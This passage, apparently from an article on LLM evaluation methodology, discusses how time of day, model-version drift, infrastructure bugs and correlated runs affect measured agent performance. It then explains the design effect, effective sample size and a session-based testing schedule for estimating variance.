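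None of these studies shows that load makes answers worse. Tschisgale and Wulff speculate that providers might shorten prompts or switch to compressed models at busy times. GPT-4o scored highest when most of North America was asleep, but they say this doesn't establish a cause. Batch size is unlikely to explain lower scores, since small rounding differences should turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or time of day, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but that denial doesn't cover OpenAI, which runs GPT-4o. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest repeating the test on a locally hosted model, where a cycle caused by shared servers should disappear.

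*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months. When one endpoint (the address that receives requests) changed on 20 November 2024, the typical prediction error moved by "nearly half an RMSE unit" in a day.

The software around a model can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep replies short. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered performance by 3%. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. They did not affect requests sent directly to the API.

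Requesting an exact model version helps, but outsiders rarely check that the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes comparing token probabilities over time, which can detect a single step of further training. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

Runs in the same session may not be independent, because they can share a server fault. InfoQ describes a 2025 bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that the routing was "sticky", so an affected session stayed affected. If 16% of sessions have such a fault, an evaluator who makes ten runs in one session has an 84% chance of never seeing it. With ten separate sessions, that chance falls to 17%.

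Nicholson tested shared memory directly by feeding each answer into the next prompt. At temperature 0.7, the average word overlap between answers rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.47 to 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0, the overlap rose for gpt-4o-mini but fell for Llama.

If a service is deterministic, ten runs with the same seed give the same answer ten times, so they count as only one independent run. However, "fixed seeds" can mean that the program sets the seed before each run or only once at the start. Nicholson fixed the seeds for Llama, but almost every answer at temperature 0.7 was still different, possibly because the program set the seed only once.

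### Why 456 runs can count as 114

Runs of the same task also form clusters. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company, with four runs for each of 114 tasks. No run broke a rule that limits the agent to one tool call per message.

Huang treats the 114 tasks as the independent units, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the violation rate. The bound would be 0.66% if all 456 runs were independent.

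Suppose one task in 100 always makes the agent break the rule and the others never do. A random set of 114 tasks would include no such task 32% of the time, and running each task four times wouldn't change that. If every run instead had an independent 1% chance of a violation, all 456 runs would pass only 1% of the time.

Huang calls the 0.66% bound optimistic, which is right when it is applied to new tasks. It is a valid bound on the average violation rate for these 114 tasks, as long as the runs of each task don't influence one another.

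### The design effect

The truth for new tasks usually lies between treating every run as independent and treating each task as a single observation. The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. The effective number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by the design effect.

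With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 456 runs are therefore equivalent to about 182 independent runs, and the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1.6%. Setting ρ to 0 gives Huang's 0.66%, and setting it to 1 gives 2.6%. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because how violations cluster can't be estimated from data that contain none.

When runs have mixed outcomes, an evaluator can estimate the correlation from D:

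ρ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the overall success rate and D is the average over tasks. This is Fleiss' kappa with success and failure as the two categories. GPT-5's results in the tests of computer-use agents by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues imply a correlation between 0.50 and 0.75.

With a correlation that high, repeating the same tasks soon stops helping. If ρ is 0.5, running 114 tasks any number of times gives no more information than 228 independent runs.

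### A schedule that separates the sources of variation

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend hourly tests for a full week with at least ten runs each time, or 1,680 runs for one task. That would suit a search for cycles, but most evaluators also want to cover many tasks. They could use a schedule like this:

1. Choose 30 tasks at random from the kind that matters.
2. Hold one session a day for two weeks, each at a random hour.
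3. In each session, run every task three times in random order. Give each run an empty memory, freshly reset tools and a new seed.
4. Record the time, model version, settings, seed and service for each run.

Running sessions at random hours is safer than running them at a regular interval. For example, sessions exactly 21 hours apart would cover every day of the week and eight times of day but always fall at the same point of a 21-hour cycle. The evaluator should also check the provider's incident log for the test dates. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), for instance, records the faults of that summer.

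The schedule produces 1,260 runs, which the evaluator can compare in pairs. The table gives invented results for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

| Pairs of runs | Share with different outcomes | Sources of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same session | 0.10 | Randomness in each run |
| Same task, different sessions | 0.16 | The above, plus changes over time |
| Different tasks, different sessions | 0.42 | All of the above, plus differences between tasks |

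An evaluator who made every run in one session would report a D of about 0.10, but for a user who came back another day, D would be 0.16. The last row makes sense only for outcomes that all tasks share, such as success and failure. To calculate error bars, the evaluator should resample whole tasks and whole sessions, because resampling single runs would treat the runs as independent.

The same breakdown shows where to spend more runs. With T tasks, S sessions and R runs of each task per session, the variance of the average success rate on new tasks is roughly

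V(task)/T + V(session)/S + V(run)/(T × S × R)

where each V is the variance from one source. Suppose these are 0.12, 0.001 and 0.119. The schedule above then gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Using 60 tasks and seven sessions takes the same 1,260 runs and lowers it to 4.7. A company that will use a single prompt every day has no other tasks to average over, so it should spread its runs over more sessions instead.
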